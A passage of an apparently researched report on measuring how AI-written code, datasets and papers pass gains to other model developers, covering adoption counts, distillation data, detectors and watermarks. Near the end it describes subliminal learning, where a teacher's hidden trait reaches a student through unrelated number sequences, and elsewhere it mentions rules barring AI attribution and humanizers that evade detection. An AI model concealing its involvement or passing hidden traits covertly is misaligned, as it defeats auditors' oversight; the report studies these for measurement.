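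In *Agentic Much?* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues looked at whole projects instead. They searched for traces of 63 coding tools, including configuration files and branch names as well as commit markers. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), they repeated the search on projects created after August 2025.

| Source | What it counted | Date | Share with AI traces |
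|---|---|---|---|
| AI Focus | All public commits, Claude Code only | Week of 16 March 2026 | 4.5% |
| Amplifying | 1,990 recent pull requests | Late November 2026 | 17.8% |
| Robbes and colleagues | 128,018 projects | February 2026 | 22–29% |
| Robbes and colleagues | 12,794 new projects | April 2026 | 72–76% |
| Zarzycki | 22,854 popular repositories, instruction files only | October 2026 | 26.3% |

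Robbes and colleagues count a project as an adopter if they find a single trace, so the 72% figure doesn't mean that agents wrote 72% of the code. Among the new projects with traces, the median share of AI-assisted commits was close to 30%, compared with about 10% among the older ones. The new sample may also exaggerate adoption, because projects needed at least 100 commits within a few months to qualify, which favours projects where agents do much of the work.

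The growth in adoption is easier to establish than its level. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that the same team put adoption at 15–19% of projects in October 2025. By April 2026, the team's conservative estimate for its large sample of older projects had reached 26%.

Amplifying also publishes a total of 225.8 million "units" of work by 22 agents, but this total counts both commits and pull requests. In its data, Claude Code has about 45 commits for every pull request it opened, while Copilot has only about two. Replit's agent saves a commit after every prompt, so a user who asks for ten small corrections produces ten units.

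Even the index's percentages are unstable. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) put the agent-marked share of sampled pull requests at 32.5% in late September. A later version of the page gave 21% for late October and 17.8% a month after that. In a random sample of 1,990, chance would usually shift the share by less than two percentage points. Agent use probably didn't fall by almost half in two months, so sampling times or detection methods may have affected the result. A separate October count, limited to 32 programming languages, gave 30.1%.

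Many of the pull requests in these totals also went to projects that only their own developers use. For *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (2026), Popescu, Gros and colleagues collected 111,969 pull requests from June to August 2025 and checked how many stars (public bookmarks) each repository had.

| Author of the pull request | In repositories with no stars | In repositories with at least 100 stars |
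|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 75.3% | 2.4% |
| Claude Code | 51.7% | 10.4% |
| People | 40.5% | 25.0% |

These data are more than a year old, and agents have since spread to larger projects. The data are still a good reason to give the count of widely used packages more weight than any total for GitHub. An agent-written app with one user adds to the GitHub total without contributing to D.

### Why the true share is higher

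When markers are present, they reliably show that AI was involved. Robbes and colleagues checked 399 of the commits their method flagged and found only eight clear errors. The method misses AI-assisted commits far more often than it wrongly flags other commits, because developers can switch the markers off and some agents never add them. Amplifying points out that markers can also disappear when a project squashes several commits into one. Code that people write with an AI editor often appears under their own names.

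Some projects instruct coding agents not to disclose AI use. Zarzycki used a language model to classify the rules in agents' instruction files. Of the files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% prohibited AI attribution and 3.5% required it. For pull request descriptions, 5.7% required disclosure and 1.9% prohibited it. A researcher who reads only commits would therefore miss some AI use that contributors disclosed in pull request descriptions.

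Indirect evidence suggests that the missing share is large. The median commit without an AI marker added 10 lines of code in the older projects that Robbes and colleagues studied, and 29 in the new ones. They consider such a large increase in human output implausible and suspect that agents wrote many of the unmarked commits. Their suspicion is reasonable, but people also tend to add code in larger pieces when they start a project than when they maintain one. A comparison with new projects from before coding agents existed would separate the two explanations.

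So at least 5.32% of commits to those packages in July 2026 involved AI. The share of code that AI wrote could be lower, since a marked commit may be mostly a person's work. AI's contribution to capabilities could also be lower, because a marked commit may not improve the speed or quality of training.

### Machine learning libraries

Three of the projects D would be most likely to use have described how they handle AI-written code. PyTorch is a library for building and training models, Transformers is Hugging Face's library for loading and adapting them, and vLLM is a program for running them efficiently. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) lists Transformers and vLLM among the four public projects with the most contributors in 2025.

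Under PyTorch's guidance from May 2026, people should read every line of AI-written code they use in place of their own. Unreviewed AI code stays out of the main repository. The guidance also covers using many agents to work through the backlog of bugs too minor for a person to spend days on. Such fixes are useful, but most are unlikely to make training much faster.

PyTorch's developers keep unreviewed AI code in separate experimental repositories, and these may matter more to D than the main one. Some of the experiments use hill climbing, in which an agent repeatedly makes small changes and keeps those that improve a score. Karpathy's agent found its 11% speed-up in much the same way. A count of commits to the main PyTorch repository would leave out these experiments.

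AI can also contribute after a person has written a change. PyTorch's *mergedog* (2026) describes a tool that takes over approved pull requests and guides them through the remaining checks. The tool starts Claude when a problem needs some intelligence, and adds commits if necessary. The finished change can then contain both human-written code and AI-written corrections, which makes a simple split between human and AI code misleading.

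Transformers has had more trouble with AI contributions. In *Contribute to Transformers*, Hugging Face asks first-time contributors not to use coding agents for pull requests, because the maintainers cannot keep up with reviewing them. *Extracting Signal from the Noise*, also from Hugging Face, shows dozens of pull requests labeled "Code agent slop", most of which the maintainers closed within minutes of each other. It found that most individual contributions were incomplete or wrong, but that they tended to cluster around real problems. A rejected pull request can therefore still help maintainers find a bug, although it never becomes a marked commit.

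The number of pull requests that agents open is a poor measure of how much of their code enters a major library. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and Pathak, 2026) examined about 33,000 pull requests from five agents and found that the unmerged ones tended to be larger and often failed the project's automatic tests.

Amplifying reports high merge rates, such as 91% for Claude Code, but a developer working alone can approve an agent's work without anyone else looking at it. Even in a sample of 268 merged pull requests from projects that belonged to organisations or had at least ten stars, 56% had no human reviewer other than the author.

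At vLLM, agents have a more regular role. In the MLSys talk *Rethinking Open Source Contribution in the Age of AI Agents*, a core maintainer complains of AI-written changes that look correct but reflect a misunderstanding of the design, yet accepts that "agents are now part of how vLLM gets built". *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) reports that the project merged 1,918 commits in June 2026. Each night, a bot compares test results with the previous night's, looks for the commit that caused any new failure, and prepares a pull request to undo it. It proposes about 1.5 reverts a day, each of which a maintainer must approve, and identifies the right failure and commit around 70% of the time.

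These proposals show why the number of commits is a poor measure of value. If the maintainers accept one, vLLM gains an AI-made commit that only restores the program to an earlier state. That can help users who would otherwise have had a slow or broken version, but it does not make the software faster than it was in that earlier state.

Neither PyTorch's guidance nor Luu's account estimates what share of the merged code AI wrote, or how much that code sped anything up. The speed gains from Karpathy's agent and the NanoGPT speedrun were measured on small language models. They show that AI-written training code can be useful, but D's multiplier of 1.10 for a borrowed routine is still an assumption about adoption.

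### More code and better models

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Releases are closer to what D can use, so counting activity could exaggerate AI's effect on shared software several times over. Releases are also an imperfect measure, because one may contain a single documentation fix while another speeds up training for every user.

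Some of the extra activity is rewriting. Popescu and colleagues followed merged code for up to three weeks and found that people and agents changed agent-written code more than human-written code. That could mean the agents' code was worse, or that developers used agents in young projects where all the code was changing quickly. Either way, several commits may produce only one lasting improvement.

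Much AI-written code is also about AI but doesn't improve how models are trained. Amplifying found that 36% of the agent work it could classify was in AI and machine learning repositories, and commented that "AI is indeed building itself". But among the new projects in the study by Robbes and colleagues, the most over-represented topics were agents, their skills and the tools that connect them to other software. Such projects may help D's engineers work faster, but most are unlikely to reduce the compute D needs for a given level of performance.

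The share of commits with an AI marker can be far from the share of the gain they produce. Suppose a year of updates to a training library makes D's training 1.20 times as fast, and 50 of that year's 1,000 commits (5%) had an AI marker. If every commit contributed equally, the marked ones would make training about 1.01 times as fast. But if one marked commit contained a routine that made training 1.10 times as fast, it would account for just over half the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The marked commits could also have contributed nothing, while an unmarked commit written by an agent supplied most of the speed-up.

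### Measuring what the code adds

D could train the same model on the same chips with the versions of its main libraries from the beginning and the end of a year. The difference in speed would be an approximate upper limit on what AI-written updates had contributed, and D could measure it without knowing who wrote any of the updates. If a year of updates made training only 1.02 times as fast, AI's contribution to the speedup would be small even if agents had written every update.

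The ceiling could be too low in a few ways. Some updates make software slower and hide the gains from others. In May 2026, for example, vLLM released a version that badly slowed one model on one type of Nvidia hardware, because the project did not yet have a system to test speed before release. An old library might also fail to run on new chips, which would make the comparison impossible. D would also have to separately test any training routine it copied from outside its usual libraries.

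If the ceiling were high, researchers would need to find which changes were responsible. They could test versions from between the two dates and narrow the search to the intervals where speed jumped. vLLM already has much of the tooling for this. It measures speed and accuracy every night on 17 combinations of model and hardware, and its developers can compare any two versions directly. Similar tests for training libraries would take more compute, but researchers could start with small models and confirm the largest gains at a bigger scale.

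The researchers could then ask the people who wrote those changes how they had used AI. Interviewing a few dozen people about important changes would be more informative than counting markers on thousands of unimportant commits. The researchers could also check how many developers had adopted each change, at least among those willing to disclose which versions they use.

The results could support either side of the dispute over own-use rules. Yearly ceilings of about 1.02 across the main libraries would suggest that updates to shared software contribute too little to justify ledgers, and supporters of a wider count would have to rely more on copied routines, data and papers. If the updates made training 1.20 times as fast and agents had written most of the changes behind that speedup, D could gain as much from its libraries as the 1.15 it gains from its own use of AI.

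## How AI-generated data and AI-assisted papers reach other developers

Code from the commons mostly makes training faster or cheaper, whereas data also changes what a model can do. If developer D trains a model on worked solutions that another company's model wrote, D's model may pick up some of the other model's skill, even if D has never run the other model.

### How a model's output becomes training data

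AI-generated data reaches other developers most directly through generated answers. A developer collects questions, sends them to a strong model (the teacher), saves the replies, and trains its own model (the student) to predict them word by word. The developer may also save the teacher's reasoning traces, which are the working it wrote before answering. The student then learns to produce similar working, which helps especially with maths and programming.

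A teacher can also supply judgements, known as preference labels. A developer generates two answers to the same question, asks the teacher which is better, and trains the student to make the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. The student may have written both answers itself, so the text can contain little sign of the teacher. UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023, contains GPT-4's ratings of about 256,000 answers, and Hugging Face used it to train its Zephyr model.

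Filters are the hardest of these to notice. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) explain in *The FineWeb Datasets* how Hugging Face made FineWeb-Edu, a well-known early example:

1. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, rated nearly half a million web pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5.
2. The team trained a small, cheap classifier to imitate the ratings.
3. The classifier scored all of FineWeb, a collection of about 15 trillion tokens of web text. (A token is a word or part of one.)
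4. The team kept the pages that scored at least 3, which left about 1.3 trillion tokens.

In a test with a small language model, training on the filtered text instead of the full collection raised the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. People wrote most of the pages, but Llama's ratings determined which ones stayed. Another firm's model likewise filtered D's invented dataset for quality.

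DataComp-LM, another project from 2024, used AI output less directly. Its classifier selected web pages that resembled good examples, many of which came from OpenHermes 2.5, a dataset written largely by GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore influenced which pages the project kept, although it did not rate any of them.

### From QwQ-32B to Olmo 3

There is a good public record of how one dataset of reasoning traces passed through several organisations. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, describe how they used QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, to produce OpenThoughts3, a dataset of 1.2 million examples. They gathered questions in maths, programming and science, and had QwQ-32B answer each one many times. They then trained a smaller Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the dataset to produce OpenThinker3-7B.

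The Allen Institute took questions and reasoning traces from OpenThoughts3 for Dolci Think SFT, one of the datasets used to train Olmo 3. Some of the traces stopped before reaching an answer. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the institute generated new traces for those questions with the same model, QwQ-32B, and raised the maximum length from 16,000 tokens to 32,000. A ledger would have to record the new traces as the institute's own use of AI and the copied ones as inherited, although QwQ-32B wrote both.

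Before training the largest version of Olmo 3, the institute also removed replies in which a model identified itself as something other than Olmo. This is a sensible way to keep Olmo from introducing itself as another company's product, but it also removes one of the few signs in the text of where it came from.

The same approach has since spread to agents, models that use software tools over many steps. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) applies it to their training data and compares several agents with 32 billion parameters.

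### What the dataset added

OpenThinker3-7B averaged 55.3% over twelve tests of maths, programming and science. A model without the extra training, apparently the Qwen model that OpenThinker3-7B started from, averaged 24.0%. On AIME 2025, a difficult maths competition for school pupils, the score rose from 8.0% to 53.3%. Guha and colleagues had removed training examples that closely matched their test questions, and had not used AIME 2025 to design the dataset, so leaked questions probably don't explain most of that gain. But on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, the score fell slightly, from 12.7% to 10.2%.

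To design the dataset, Guha and colleagues ran more than a thousand controlled experiments. Each one changed a single step of the recipe, produced 31,600 examples, and trained the same Qwen model on them. The results complicate any attempt to estimate a dataset's value from a description of how someone made it:

- QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on the tests.
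- None of the methods for removing wrong or weak answers helped significantly.
- Questions from one or two good sources worked better than a mixture from eight or sixteen.
- In maths, the best questions written by a model led to an average score of 58.8%, and the best written by people to 58.5%. A poor source led to 38.6%.

An auditor who knew only that a strong model had written a dataset could therefore badly misjudge how much it helped. The maths result also suggests that AI added little by writing the *questions*, since human-written questions did just as well.

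The effect of having AI write the answers is much harder to determine. In the experiments on question sources, DeepSeek-R1 answered every question, even when a human answer already existed, so the experiments compare AI-made datasets with each other and include none with human-written reasoning. Few organisations could pay people to write 1.2 million detailed solutions, so a dataset written without AI would probably have been far smaller.

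This makes a large difference to a regulator who subtracts what would have existed anyway. The best rival with open data, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, was only 2.1 points behind OpenThinker3-7B. If OpenThoughts3 had never existed, a developer could have used Nvidia's data and perhaps lost a couple of points. However, Nvidia's data also contains reasoning that models wrote. Without any AI-made reasoning data, the loss might have been closer to the full 31 points. (Nvidia started from a different model and added another kind of training, so the 2.1 points aren't a clean comparison of the two datasets.)

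The 31-point gain also isn't a good estimate of the typical inherited gain, because the student had only 7 billion parameters and was much weaker at reasoning than its teacher. A company whose own model already reasons better than QwQ-32B would probably gain less from the same data.

### Following models and datasets on Hugging Face

OpenThoughts is unusually well documented. Four large studies of the records on Hugging Face help show how often outsiders could trace a similar path. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) draws family trees of models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examines which models people download and what their developers disclose. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports which fields were empty in a bill of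 materials generated for each popular model. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) follows datasets instead of models.

| Study | Coverage | State of the records |
|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | 1.86 million models | 67% have a model card |
| Longpre and colleagues | 851,000 models with 97.6% of downloads, and detailed notes on 2,875 of them | Models with disclosed and available training data received about 39% of downloads in 2025 |
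| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads | 39% name a dataset |
| Li and colleagues | 430 datasets, found by starting from 83 influential ones | Undocumented sources are missing |

The two 39% figures match by coincidence. Longpre and colleagues weight models by downloads and check whether outsiders can obtain the training data. Erfan and colleagues weight all models equally and check for an entry in the datasets field. That entry may be only a name, from which D can't tell whether people or a model wrote the data.

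Disclosure has also become less common. Models with available training data received 79.3% of downloads up to 2022, about twice their 2025 share. Over the same time, the share going to models that disclosed nothing about their data rose from 9.8% to 43.1%. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since some software downloads old models automatically. Longpre and colleagues reduced this problem in some analyses by counting only downloads within a year of a model's release. The fall in disclosure is large enough that it probably reflects a real change in what developers publish.

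Laufer and colleagues found that documentation also gets shorter as models pass from one developer to the next. The card for a child model (one adapted from another model) is about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of child models' cards contain a phrase indicating that software generated them. Some families go back nearly 40 generations, so D could adopt a model whose useful documentation is many generations back.

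Family trees also miss inheritance through generated text, as in the OpenThoughts case. They connect a model to the weights it started from, if its developer recorded the link. Olmo 3 started from the Allen Institute's own weights and learned from text generated by QwQ-32B, so a tree of weights would show no relation between the two models. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) covers 2,406 datasets and reports that information about dependencies was considerably harder to obtain for datasets than for models.

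Even basic labels are often missing. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that 50.8% of models had no tag for their main task. The tagged and untagged models total 1,048,575, exactly the number of rows that fit below a header in an Excel sheet. The list may have been accidentally cut off there, so the percentage might not hold for the whole site.

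Li and colleagues came closest to what a ledger would need. They had AI agents read each dataset's documentation, including any related papers and blog posts, and identify its sources. The agents also recorded how the dataset's creators used each source, for instance by rewriting its questions or having a model write out the reasoning. People checked the doubtful cases. The resulting network had 430 datasets and 971 links.

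Maths datasets had the longest chains, with an average depth of nearly three. Nineteen datasets drew directly on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and fourteen on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. NuminaMath derives from these two and is now the source for thirteen more. The method can trace data when developers document their sources, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can't recover a source that a developer forgot or chose to hide.

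The network also showed two ways a ledger could go wrong. Nearly half of the dataset open-instruct-v1 consists of duplicates, because it includes the same source more than once. If D had entered the sources separately, it would have counted some of the gain twice. Test questions can also spread from one dataset to another. Caco-1.3M contains about 38% of the questions in the maths benchmark Omni-Math, all inherited from other datasets. A model trained on Caco could score higher on Omni-Math partly because those questions were in its training data, and D's ledger would then record an inherited gain that wasn't a real improvement.

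### When training on model output does harm

Some experiments have found that training on model output makes models worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the one before. Errors built up over the generations, and the models lost the less common parts of the original data. The damage was much smaller when a tenth of the original human text stayed in the training data.

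In that experiment, new text mostly replaced old text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, and performance no longer got steadily worse. Most developers' practice is closer to this, since they have no reason to discard good human text when a model produces more.

The type of model output matters too. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared about 600 models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The training data included ordinary web pages, pages rewritten by a small model (Mistral 7B), and textbook-style material that Mistral had generated. Rewritten pages alone were no better than ordinary ones, and textbook-style material alone was often worse. But in the larger runs, models trained on a mixture with one third rewritten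 text were five to ten times faster to reach the same accuracy at predicting text.

A speed-up of five to ten times would be a much larger compute multiplier than D's 1.25. But the comparison used unfiltered web pages, and D's dataset is already filtered, so D would probably gain much less. Predicting text more accurately also doesn't guarantee an equal improvement in useful skills.

Developers can protect themselves from a bad dataset by testing it in a small training run first. They have less protection against AI-written text that they unknowingly collect from the web. A ledger would also omit this text, whether it helped or harmed the model.

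Damage could also build up more slowly if many developers draw on the same sources. Li and colleagues found 41 new general-purpose datasets from 2024 with no earlier source in their network, but only five from 2025. They also built a collection of 570,000 questions directly from original sources, and it scored far higher on a measure of variety than OpenThoughts3, which is twice as large. But they did not test whether the extra variety produced a better model, and Guha and colleagues got their best results from only one or two sources. Narrow data may work well for one round of training and cause problems after several, but these experiments don't show whether it does.

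### AI-written wording in papers

AI can help researchers with a paper's wording, ideas, experiments, or code, and some of these kinds of help benefit D much more than others. If a model only corrected the English in the paper that introduced D's training schedule, the schedule would have been the same without the model, but if the model proposed the schedule, the paper might not have existed without it.

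Most estimates of AI use in papers detect only the wording. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) explains a common method, which doesn't try to decide whether any particular paper contains AI-written text. It estimates the share in a whole collection from the way word frequencies have changed. A simple version with one word goes like this:

*observed rate = (1 − share) × human rate + share × AI rate*

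Suppose "pivotal" appears in 1% of human-written sentences and 5% of model-written ones. If it appears in 2% of the sentences in a collection, the model-written share is (2 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or 25%. The real method uses many words at once and finds the share that makes the whole collection most likely.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed rates. If newer models used "pivotal" in only 3% of sentences, the same observation would mean a share of 50%. If people had picked up the word from reading AI-written text, the share would be lower than 25%. The method also can't show whether a model wrote a sentence from scratch or polished a person's draft.

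*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) collects earlier estimates. For computer science papers on arXiv, one study put the figure at up to 35% by January 2024, and another at up to 22% by September. Researchers probably didn't use AI less over those eight months, so the 13-point gap gives a sense of how uncertain these estimates are. For Nature portfolio journals, the second study's estimate was up to 9%. These figures are about two years old, and the share in computer science has very likely risen since.

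AI-written text is not a sign that a paper is influential. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which samples 2,000 computer science papers a month, reports that papers rejected by the machine learning conference ICLR tended to contain more of it than accepted ones. This finding doesn't show that AI made the rejected papers worse, since weaker or less experienced writers may use it more.

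Better wording still helps other developers somewhat, because they can understand a clear paper faster, but a large number of easily written papers slows them down. In October 2025 arXiv restricted computer science review papers, which summarise other people's research, a task well suited to language models.

### Research that AI systems carried out

Two AI systems have produced papers that passed peer review. Sakana submitted three papers produced by its AI Scientist-v2 to an ICLR workshop in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana then withdrew it, as agreed in advance. Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

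Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, consider such acceptances weak evidence. NeurIPS has twice had two separate committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. AI systems can also produce papers cheaply, so a company could submit many and announce only those accepted.

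Kirgis and colleagues tried a stricter test. They gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model credit, computing time for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the submissions then reviewed the results.

The agents completed all the engineering without help, but both papers failed clearly, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas much like the original researchers' but rejected them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research.

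The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. A repeat of one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems, so the failures were not limited to one model. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, which may well do better.

The successful engineering matters for D because people can supply the judgement that these agents lacked. A researcher could choose the question, have agents build and run the experiments, and then write the paper without AI. Estimates based on wording would miss the AI use, even though AI had done most of the work. Formal documents may also leave out such help. The 81-page system card didn't mention GPT-5.6 Sol's part in training a smaller model, Luna, although Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised this help and said it had saved researchers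 several weeks.

There is little evidence so far that other developers have adopted methods discovered by AI. Google reported in 2025 that its system AlphaEvolve had found a change that cut the training time of its Gemini models by about 1%, but in that case Google was using its own system's discovery. Kirgis and colleagues list fifteen tests and demonstrations of AI research, and none of the entries mentions another developer taking up the result. However, the list covers how researchers judged the work, so it could easily leave out cases of adoption. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants do build on earlier records, including the few that AI agents helped to set, but only to train a very small model.

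### Data as the largest route

On this evidence, developers probably inherit gains from other people's AI mainly through data. Data is the only route for which public records link a particular model to a public dataset with a measured effect, and that dataset to another organisation's major model family. OpenThoughts3 also produced a large improvement in a controlled setting, though only for a small model and mostly in maths, programming and science.

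The case for ranking data above papers is fairly strong, because AI's best-documented contribution to papers is still the wording. Papers may be the more important source of progress overall, since ideas borrowed from papers and libraries accounted for most of the improvement in the speedrun, but people appear to have come up with nearly all of those ideas. This could change quickly, because a single AI-discovered method as useful as Muon would reach every developer who read the paper, without a dataset or shared library.

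The claim that data contributes more than code is less certain. OpenThoughts measured test scores, while studies of code count commits or measure training speed, and nobody has compared the two on the same scale. The ranking may also be different for the largest companies. They can have their own models write the data they need, so the gain comes from their own use of AI, and they publish too little for outsiders to tell how much they take from the commons.

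## Whether an inherited gain can be measured

To fill in one line of its ledger, developer D has to find out whether AI helped make the borrowed item, whether D's model learned anything from it, and how much the model improved as a result. An honest disclosure marker answers the first question with little effort. Without a marker, D needs a test that can be run on the item itself.

### Detecting AI-written code

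Detectors look for habits of style, such as how the author names variables or lays out a file. They can be very accurate on code much like their training data. *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) reports a detector that made only 601 mistakes on 100,000 such samples.

Detectors do far worse on unfamiliar code. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on solutions to algorithm problems in three programming languages, then tested them on other languages and other kinds of software, including research code. It scored them by macro-F1, which averages a detector's performance on human code and on AI code and is 1 for a perfect detector. The average score was 0.63 on familiar code, 0.42 when only the language was new, and about 0.20 when the kind of software was new. On the whole test, random guessing scored 0.46 and every trained detector did worse. D's training routine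 is research code, so this result is more relevant to D than the 601 mistakes are.

*Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Code Models for AI-Generated Code Detection* (2026) reports milder failures. One detector misclassified 14% of samples in C++ and Java, which it was trained on, and about 20% in C and JavaScript, which were absent from its training data. Another misclassified 38% of the JavaScript samples.

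Orel and colleagues also tested detectors with four labels: human, AI, hybrid (human code that a model rewrote or completed) and adversarial (AI code meant to look human). The best detector labelled 58% of the hybrid code as fully AI-made and only 2% as human. That mistake wouldn't matter to a regulator who only wants to know whether AI helped, but it would matter for assigning partial credit. The detector's more serious mistake was giving 23% of the human code one of the three AI labels.

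If those rates held for 1,000 commits to a training library, 50 of which involved AI, the detector would catch about 49 of the 50 but also flag about 221 of the 950 human commits. Fewer than one flag in five would be correct. If AI had helped with 300 of the commits, nearly two flags in three would be correct. Detectors are therefore least useful in mature projects where AI-written commits are still rare.

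### Detecting AI-written text

For papers, AI-text detectors become unreliable once people or models edit the text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on research abstracts. When a model lightly edited abstracts from 2013–2015, which people had almost certainly written, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. For edited abstracts from 2023–2025, the figures were 80% and 49%. But the detectors caught fewer than 4% of abstracts that a model had rewritten and a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI text, had then reworked.

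These errors are a particular problem for D. A detector may well flag a paper because a model corrected its English, but it has no model-written text to detect if a model supplied the idea and a person did the writing.

Detectors do better when they only have to flag text written entirely by AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested the same two products on essays from before ChatGPT and found very few false alarms when it counted only the label for fully AI-written text. With GPTZero, also counting "mixed" labels and accepting lower confidence raised false alarms about tenfold. Mixed authorship, however, is the most important kind for a ledger to identify.

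Human editing also distorts detectors' scores. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 documents before and after professional editing and found that the same edits raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'. *MixDetect* (2026) estimates AI editing word by word, which is closer to what D needs, but warns against using its method as the sole basis for high-stakes decisions.

A watermark avoids some of these problems because the AI company adds the signal deliberately. Since August, EU rules have required providers to mark AI-generated content. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), new Claude models will use a secret key in place of ordinary random numbers when they choose between equally suitable words. Someone with the key can check whether a passage fits the pattern. The mark fades with heavy rewriting, and it can't be used to tell whether Claude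 wrote a text or heavily edited it. It is also sparse in code, where a different word might break the program, so in D's routine it would mostly be in the comments. Regulators and some other organisations can already apply to use the detector, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

### Watermarks that survive training

A watermark can also help show that a model learned from AI-generated text. The best-studied test builds on a method that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced. In the version used for the test, it works like this:

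1. Before the model picks each token, a program combines a secret key with the previous few tokens and uses the result to select a quarter of the vocabulary as "green".
2. The program makes the green tokens somewhat more likely.
3. Someone with the key later works out which tokens were green and counts them.

About 2,500 of 10,000 tokens in unmarked text would be green by chance. If a text had 2,700 green tokens, the probability of a count at least that high by chance (the p-value) would be about two in a million.

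*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a student model picks up the same preference for green tokens, an effect the paper calls radioactivity. The teacher, Llama 2, wrote 100,000 instructions with answers, and the student was an older Llama model. Under the null hypothesis, the student had never trained on watermarked text, so each token it produced had the usual one-in-four chance of being green.

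An auditor who counts green tokens in the student's ordinary output will find almost nothing, because the student learned to prefer them only when they follow particular sequences of tokens. Sander and colleagues therefore fed marked text through the student and checked which token it predicted next at each point. They counted each combination of tokens only once and skipped any sequence the student could have copied from earlier in the text. Without these precautions, testing a student's written answers produced p-values below 10^-30 even though that student had never trained on marked text.

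| What the auditor has | Marked share of training data | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The student's weights and the marked training text | 1% | Below 10^-30 |
| The student's answers and the marked training text | 1% | Below 10^-10 |
| The student's weights only | 5% | Below 10^-5 |
| The student's answers only | 10% | Below 10^-5 |

The commons is the easy case because an auditor can download the training text from a public dataset. An auditor who also has the model's weights may not need a watermark. Sander and colleagues got p-values as low as 10^-30 from membership inference, which tests whether a model is suspiciously good at predicting a particular text.

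The trace gets weaker when the watermark uses more preceding tokens. The p-value was around 10^-44 with one token but about 0.04 with four. Testing in a different language from the training data also weakened the trace. A second round of training on human text raised a typical p-value from 10^-15 to 10^-8, which is still strong evidence.

Later work has extended the method. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a newer watermark also passes to students trained on reasoning traces, though any such mark is weak where the teacher is confident of the next token. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the student received only the teacher's scores, never its text, but still acquired a detectable mark, which matters for preference labels. The mark remained detectable after further training, though deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it more.

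None of this measures a gain, so an auditor could be almost certain that a student model had learned from its teacher and still not know whether it had become more capable. The student model in Sander and colleagues' experiment averaged 15.7 on four tests of knowledge, maths and programming both before and after training on fully watermarked data, although it improved on a fifth test, MMLU.

The method would also miss D's dataset, because a watermark can only mark text that a model generated. Another firm's model filtered the dataset, but people may have written every page that remained.

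### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student model can learn things from a dataset that a person wouldn't find by reading it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this in experiments that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". The data didn't mention cats, but a student trained on it sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. They called this transfer subliminal learning.

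They attributed the transfer to a shared starting point. If teacher and student began as the same model, training on any of the teacher's outputs tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's, including the weights behind the preference for cats. Other researchers traced the effect to a small number of "divergence tokens", where teachers with different preferences would have produced different tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), hiding those tokens from the student mostly stops the transfer.

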